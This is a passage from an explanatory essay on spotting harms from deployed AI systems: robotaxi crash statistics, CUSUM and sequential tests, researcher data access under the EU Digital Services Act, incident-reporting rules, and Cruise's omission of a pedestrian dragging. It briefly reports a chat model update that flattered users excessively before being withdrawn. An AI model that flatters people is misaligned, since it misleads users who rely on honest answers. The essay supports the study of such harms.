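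The baselines also differ a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and they used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's figure reflects the busier parts of the city. Waymo's cars there had 76% fewer injury crashes than even the lower baseline, so there is still a benefit, but its size is less certain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that dividing crashes by miles is not enough if the roads and driving conditions don't match.

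Another criticism is that almost half of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This matters less for pedestrians, because an empty car does not protect someone on foot. The exclusion of freeways is more serious. Jackson and colleagues report that 56.7% of pedestrian crashes on expressways were fatal, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how safe pedestrians would be on freeways.

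The check that Rahwan imagined is therefore possible for injuries, but only for Waymo. It can't be used to compare carmakers, because the United States does not require companies to report their mileage and only Waymo publishes enough of it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

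*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes, such as the share that happen at junctions. This can point to something worth investigating, but it can't show whether pedestrians are in more danger. If a carmaker halved its passenger deaths and pedestrian deaths stayed the same, pedestrians would make up a larger share of the people its cars killed.

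### Counting commoner events

The test needs about nine expected events, whatever type of event is tracked, so tracking a more common type shortens the wait. The last row of this table uses an invented rate.

| Event | Expected rate | Miles for nine events | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths, whole country | 2.03 per billion miles | 4.4 billion | 21 years |
| Pedestrian injuries, whole country | 22 per billion miles | 410 million | 2 years |
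| Pedestrian injury crashes, Waymo's baseline | 343 per billion miles | 26 million | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Hard braking near a pedestrian | 1 per 10,000 miles | 90,000 | Under 4 hours |

Observation can also give quick answers about other common events. San Francisco recorded six incidents involving driverless cars on an ordinary Saturday in December 2025. At that rate, the city would expect nine within two days.

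But a substitute measure may not rise and fall with the harm it stands for. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of pedestrians killed in the United States rose by 16%, from 6,080 to 7,080, while NHTSA's estimate of the number injured fell by 17%. Someone who watched only injuries would have thought that walking was getting safer. This may be partly because cars have become heavier and taller, so they are more likely to kill the people they hit.

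A car that fails to detect people in dark clothing won't brake for them, so its record will show less hard braking than before, which an engineer might mistake for an improvement. The number of complaints depends on whether people know where to complain and think it worthwhile, and a television report can double it overnight without any change in the cars.

A blocked ambulance is different because it is a harm in itself. But if nothing touches the car, the event doesn't belong in a crash database, so somebody has to count it separately.

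A substitute measure is more convincing if it has tracked the harm in the past and there is a clear reason why it should. Even then, it is safest to use it as an early warning and keep counting deaths to confirm later whether the warning was right.

### Looking every week

So far, the investigator has chosen a distance in advance and tested once. In practice, she would look at new figures every week. If she applied the usual 5% test each time and stopped at the first alarm, her chance of a false alarm would grow with each look, reaching about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks.

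A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, allows for this by adding up small excesses. Engineers have used it since the 1950s to monitor factories. The rule is:

new total = old total + this week's count − allowance

If the result is below zero, the total resets to zero. The allowance lies between the usual count and the count that would indicate a problem, so the total tends to stay low in ordinary weeks and climb when something has changed.

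A hypothetical city usually gets four reports a week of robotaxis obstructing fire engines, and wants to know if the rate doubles. It sets the allowance at six and raises an alarm when the total reaches eight. A fault enters the fleet in week 5.

| Week | Reports | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 6 | 0 |
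| 5 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 3 + 9 − 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 + 8 − 6 | 8 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming. A rule that judged each week separately would have to wait for a week with 12 or 13 reports to give as few false alarms as this chart. With these settings, an ordinary fleet sets off the alarm about once in 33 years. A doubling in weekly reports takes four or five weeks to detect on average, and a smaller rise, from four reports a week to six, takes about four months.

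The city also has to adjust for growth in the fleet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving driverless cars with the miles companies reported in California. The number of incidents tended to rise while the rate per mile tended to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the rate is only a rough estimate.

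A sequential test is another way to look repeatedly without raising too many false alarms. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. For a possible doubling of pedestrian deaths, the investigator calculates:

score = 2^(deaths so far) ÷ e^(deaths expected so far)

Each death doubles the score, because a death is twice as likely if the rate has doubled. Each mile without a death lowers it slightly. She raises an alarm if the score reaches 16, which is the 80% power divided by the 5% false-alarm rate, and decides the rate is normal if it falls to about 0.2. If seven pedestrians had died when only two deaths were expected, the deaths would have multiplied the score by 128 and the miles driven would have divided it by 7.4. The score would be about 17, so she could raise the alarm then. When the rate really has doubled, this test needs between five and six expected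 deaths on average, rather than nine. That would cut the wait for a fleet like Waymo's from 21 years to about 13.

US health officials use a similar method for new vaccines. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines the records of several large healthcare organisations and, usually every week, compares the number of illnesses after vaccination with the number expected. Its statisticians use a version of Wald's test that doesn't require them to guess in advance how much the risk has risen. In 2008 this monitoring showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox was causing more fever-related seizures than separate injections. Klein and colleagues confirmed in 2010 that the risk had roughly doubled, with one extra seizure for about every 2,300 children vaccinated. Officials had already withdrawn their preference for the combined vaccine.

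The seizures were rare, but the system recorded how many children had received each vaccine and what happened to them afterwards. Outsiders don't even know how many miles most driverless fleets have driven.

### Watching a thousand measures

A company can't know in advance which measures will reveal an emergent problem, so it may track a thousand of them, such as crashes with cyclists, complaints from each district and hard braking in rain.

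Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 measures have really got worse, and that each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| | Measures | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Really worse | 10 | 8 |
| Unchanged | 990 | about 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 58 |

As with the bot detectors, most alarms are false, and only about one in seven is real. CUSUM charts have the same weakness. A chart like the city's gives a false alarm only once in 33 years, but if the company ran a thousand of them, it would get one about every 12 days.

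The strictest solution is to divide the 5% by 1,000, so that each measure has only a 0.005% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm across all the measures is then at most 5%. But detecting a doubling takes about 33 expected events instead of nine, so the company has to wait almost four times as long.

The company can often do better by testing each of the 58 alarms again on new data. About six of the eight real problems and two or three of the 50 false ones would pass the second test, so roughly 70% of the remaining alarms would be real. This requires a second period of observation, during which the harm continues. It also works only with new data, because a measure that stood out in the old data would stand out again if tested on the same data.

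### Warning signs from ecology

All these methods detect a problem only after the harm, or something close to it, has increased. Rahwan hoped to learn about earlier signs from nature, and asked in the Quanta Magazine interview what the machine equivalent of colony collapse would be. Ecologists have looked for such signs in lakes, fisheries and other systems that can change suddenly after years of apparent stability.

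The best-known candidate for an early warning sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. A marble in a deep bowl quickly rolls back to the centre after a push. If the bowl gradually becomes flatter, the marble returns more slowly, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge. Somebody who couldn't see the bowl could still notice the change by timing the marble's return.

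A simple equation shows what to measure:

next week's deviation = r × this week's deviation + random disturbance

The closer r is to 1, the slower the recovery. If r is 0.5, half of a deviation is gone after a week. If r is 0.9, losing half takes between six and seven weeks. When recovery is slower, successive measurements resemble one another more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so their effects accumulate, and the variance is about four times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5.

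Scheffer and colleagues (*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, 2009) argued that many different systems should show these signs, because the mathematics near certain kinds of tipping point is the same. This would be useful for software that nobody fully understands, since an observer could get a warning without knowing the mechanism. An experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2011) supports the idea. They slowly added predatory fish to a lake in the American Midwest, compared it with an unaltered neighbouring lake, and found warning signs more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

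In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) objected that much of the other evidence came from researchers picking historical collapses and looking for warning signs in the years before them. The prosecutor's fallacy is to argue that because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, someone who matches it is rarely innocent. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the ones that had collapsed by chance. The usual statistics gave too many false warnings in this group, because a system has to drift a long way in one direction to collapse by chance, and such a drift can look like slow recovery.

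The objection means that finding warning signs before a known disaster is poor evidence that they would have been useful at the time. To find out how often the signs appear without a collapse, researchers also have to look at systems that didn't collapse. The objection doesn't refute the theory, and it doesn't apply to experiments like Carpenter's, which had a comparison lake.

Nobody appears to have shown that critical slowing down can warn of a problem in a deployed AI system. Financial markets, where many traders are programs, are perhaps the nearest test. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down before stock market crashes, though prices became more variable.

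Measuring recovery time might work for Waymo's remote assistants. As the staff get closer to their limit, a backlog caused by a small surge in requests takes longer to clear, and the company could measure this on ordinary days. But the power cut in San Francisco raised the number of requests within hours, which left little time for a gradual warning. With OpenAI's flattering update and Facebook's 2018 ranking, behaviour changed because the companies chose to release something new, so measuring recovery time beforehand would not have predicted the change.

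## Who may look, who must report and who can act

Early detection depends on who may see a system's data and who must report its failures, and it achieves little unless somebody has the power to intervene. Laws and companies control all three. A city, for example, can track how often fire engines are blocked only if somebody counts the incidents and shares the figures. California regulators can take robotaxis off the road within days, but for years they collected no figures on the cars' most common fault. Most countries have much weaker powers over feeds and chat assistants.

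### How platforms closed their data

Twitter let academics download tweets in bulk for free until 2023, when the company ended this access under Elon Musk. Much of the research on social bots, including the checks that exposed its errors, had relied on it. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, put the price of a comparable service at $5,000 a month or more. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement, but researchers had to apply to use it, and most news organisations were not eligible.

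Companies also acted against people who collected data without permission. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts they saw. The same year the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a similar study of Instagram, saying Facebook had threatened it. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had gathered tweets for its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but small groups have to pay for their legal defence even when they win.

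The companies' main argument is privacy, and they have some reason for it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and much of it reached a political consultancy. But when Facebook said that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required it to act against the New York researchers, a commission official replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest.

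Platforms later used the privacy argument to oppose a European access law. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search*, summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who said that platforms had called their data too sensitive to trust to researchers while regularly selling such data to customers. The sales make it hard to justify refusing only researchers, though they don't prove that the data are harmless.

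### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", a broad category that includes harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being.

Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request no more than they need. They don't have to work for a university or live in the EU.

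Non-public data might include how often a ranking algorithm showed a post, or the results of a company's A/B tests. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A researcher at a research organisation applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must commit to publishing the results free of charge.
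2. If the application goes to the researcher's own regulator, that regulator gives an opinion and passes it on. The regulator in the platform's country decides, and for most large platforms this is Ireland's.
3. Within 80 working days, or about four months, the regulator either explains its refusal or sends the platform a "reasoned request". This specifies the data and how the researcher will use them, for example only on a secure computer system. The regulator can extend the deadline.
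4. The platform can request changes, for instance because it doesn't have the data. Commercial secrecy is not an automatic ground for refusal, though it may justify stricter security.
5. If they still disagree, the platform can request mediation, but the regulator keeps the final decision.

Access to A/B tests would be especially valuable, because the best early evidence about Facebook's 2018 ranking change came from the company's internal research. But researchers have to request such data without knowing exactly what a company holds. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, though Weller called those published so far superficial.

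### What researchers have obtained

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said they had not approved any by mid-September.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying on the day the portal opened to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026 after finding fault on five of seven points. It did not accept the team's proof that its members worked for universities, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

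Goanta and Iamnitchi accepted much of the blame and thought strict rules were appropriate for such sensitive data. But nobody could apply until 11 months after the election's first round, and the refusal came almost four months later. The procedure may help establish the causes of past problems, but at this speed it can't provide early warning.

Access to public data should be quicker. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling report that for five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Three employees later handled them part-time, and the acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. X said that data protection required it to reject researchers outside the EU. The Commission replied that X was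 responsible for making it lawful to transfer data to them. Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that the Commission considered waits of more than two months too long, and that eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking the platform first.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's remedies, which include free access, faster decisions and an end to its contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to carry them out, that an outside audit will follow, and that an EU advisory board thought the plan insufficient. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that X had given direct access to none of the applicants in a tracker based on researchers' correspondence. A court could still overturn the Commission's decision.

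Going to a national court produced a faster result in one case. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to let Democracy Reporting International access X's public data until the end of June, so that the group could study risks around Hungary's election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court thought the group had waited too long to sue.

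Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications for public data, while X rejected about three-quarters. But approval doesn't guarantee useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface incomplete and buggy. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access.

### What counts as an incident

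A duty to report can alert a regulator to a problem before any outsider thinks to look for it, but only if the duty covers that kind of event.

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve an automated driving system and result in injury or property damage. Most minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage have been exempt since June 2025. Companies must report serious crashes within five days and others monthly.

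California's reporting rules in 2023 had gaps even for crashes. SFMTA and SFCTA's *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023) explained that the DMV did not require crash reports for driving under its commercial permits, while the state's Public Utilities Commission did not require them under its pilot permits. The DMV, the commission and NHTSA therefore had significantly different counts of crashes in San Francisco for the same periods.

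Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or sooner if somebody has died or it has disrupted critical infrastructure. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 should therefore have little practical effect before then.

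| Rule | What counts as an incident | Does a blocked street count if nobody crashes? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | A crash with an injury or enough damage to property | No |
| California's rules in mid-2023 | A crash, under some permits | No |
| Article 73 of the AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | No, because road vehicles come under separate EU rules |

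These rules also do not cover most of the harm that feeds and chat assistants might do. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to classify the largest platforms' recommendation systems as high-risk, but the final law left them out. Since August 2025, a separate article of the AI Act has required the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A suicide linked to a chatbot could qualify as a serious incident, but a week of excessive flattery probably would not, even if it affected hundreds of millions of people, unless somebody could connect it to a serious injury.

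California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but the term refers to events such as losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone.

### Stoppages that nobody had to report

In 2023, Cruise and Waymo were asking California's Public Utilities Commission for permission to expand, but no regulator in the state required reports of unplanned stops. At a hearing on 7 August, the state asked how often the companies' driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly. San Francisco's officials answered in their slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), that the city did not know. Cruise had redacted its figures on cars that staff had to retrieve, and on how long its response took, from the public version of its answers to NHTSA.

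The city had received almost 600 reports of incidents since driverless cars began operating there, and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. Firefighters had also filed about 50 reports of interference that year. These records showed that the problem was real, but not how many incidents went unreported or whether the cars were improving.

Even where companies had to report stops, the figures were of little use. The state required data on passenger stops more than 18 inches from the kerb. Cruise reported none for the quarter ending in February 2023, although city officials said stopping in a traffic lane seemed to be its cars' normal practice. Waymo's figure was redacted.

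Cruise told the state that its existing data were sufficient, and the companies objected that collecting more would be expensive or impractical. The city replied that it had used cameras to monitor its bus drivers since 2009, and that the companies were surely using similar tools to monitor their own cars. It agreed that the rules needed clear definitions, and its officials proposed counting any unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that required remote or in-person help. Each car would be recorded separately so that group stoppages would be visible.

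The engineer Steven Shladover suggested recording every request for human help. Many of these requests would have been harmless, but their number would have been the most useful figure for anticipating the stoppages of December 2025, when too many requests arrived at once.

Three days after the hearing, the state approved the expansion. In their *Application for Rehearing*, San Francisco's agencies complained that Cruise still had no duty to report what was happening on the streets. In November 2024 the state adopted new reporting rules that cover stoppages. But a year later SFCTA (2025) still thought that California's regulations lacked sufficient transparency and performance standards. It renewed the city's call for fleets to grow in steps, each depending on performance.

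In January 2026 the state asked Waymo how many cars had stalled in the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company declined to answer in public, citing trade secrets. Waymo later released the numbers of cars and stops but kept the durations confidential.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed record of requests for help could show rivals where a company's software is weak. But anyone can see a stopped car and time how long it stays, and publishing the total would reveal little about the software. The city had suggested in 2023 that the state decide in advance which figures were public, so that companies could not dispute disclosure with every report.

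### Databases built from news reports

Voluntary databases fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, lets anyone report harm or near harm involving an AI system. Most reports are news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles automatically and uses AI to classify them.

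Whether the Apollo Go stoppage counts as an incident depends on the definition used. The monitor's entry, OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, includes an AI-generated explanation that classifies the stoppage as an incident because blocking traffic harmed critical infrastructure. The AI Act would require the disruption to be irreversible, and a traffic jam isn't. The entry also lists object recognition among the system's tasks, but this doesn't mean object recognition failed, since police had not given a specific cause.

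These collections are useful for finding precedents. An engineer planning for a power cut could read about earlier robotaxi stoppages, for example. But counts from them can't show how common a problem is:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that gets recorded

Suppose chat assistants cause 100 serious incidents one year and journalists report 10 of them. The next year the assistants cause 80, but more journalists cover the subject and report 20. A database built from press reports would show incidents doubling, although they fell by a fifth. If people also had twice as many conversations with the assistants in the second year, the rate of incidents per conversation fell by 60%.

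Calculating an incident rate requires knowing what share of incidents was recorded and how much people used the system. Press reports give neither, and they are more likely to cover harms that happen in public than those in private conversations.

### What Cruise left out

A mandatory report can be misleading too, because the company writes it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to keep stopped cars out of traffic. The woman survived with serious injuries.

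Cruise told journalists about the other driver and said that its car had braked hard, but neither this account nor its first reports to NHTSA mentioned the dragging. Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played, or tried to play, the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators.

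The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV obtained the complete video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

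Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. These sums were small for a company spending well over a billion dollars a year, so losing its permits was a much greater penalty.

The reporting rule clearly covered this event, but NHTSA still did not receive the most important fact. Regulators needed independent evidence to discover the omission. Requiring companies to submit the complete video after every serious crash would make similar omissions harder, provided agency staff watched it.

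### Permits, feeds and chat assistants

A regulator that issues permits can act before anyone fully understands the cause of a problem. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, and in November 2026 it banned Waymo from freeways two days after the last reported incident. Each restriction was to last until the company satisfied the regulator. This power is blunt, because it may remove cars that are safer than human drivers.

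Most countries have no equivalent permit for a feed or a chat assistant. Facebook's executives could reject changes that their staff had tested, and no American regulator could have ordered them to adopt those changes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update voluntarily. If it had kept the update because users liked it, a regulator would have had to find some other law that the company had broken, such as one against deceptive business practices.

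The EU has gone furthest towards filling this gap. The Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices, but banning a platform is much harder and must involve a court (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November 2026, the EU used its powers to tell TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The Commission had opened an investigation that covered such effects in February 2024, and the feed kept running in the meantime.

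Chat assistants are coming under similar rules. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI will have to assess the service's systemic risks and give researchers access to data. Since that month, the AI Act has also allowed the Commission to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, though regulators have not yet shown how they would use this power over a problem like flattery. A proposed EU Kids Act would add safety requirements for chatbots, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). Privacy law can sometimes work faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

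A good reason to make feeds harder to suspend than cars is that a government with the power to switch off a feed at short notice could use it to silence critics. American Republicans have called the X decision censorship, although the part about researchers concerned access to posts that were already public. In 2024 the US Supreme Court also said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech.

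A narrower power might avoid some of this danger. A regulator could order a company to restore the previous version of a ranking or a model for a few weeks while it investigated a sudden rise in harm. Officials would not have to decide which posts or answers were acceptable. Restoring an earlier model can take about a day, as OpenAI showed in April 2025. The order would help little with a problem that had built up over several versions, and the regulator would still need figures from the company to know that harm had risen.
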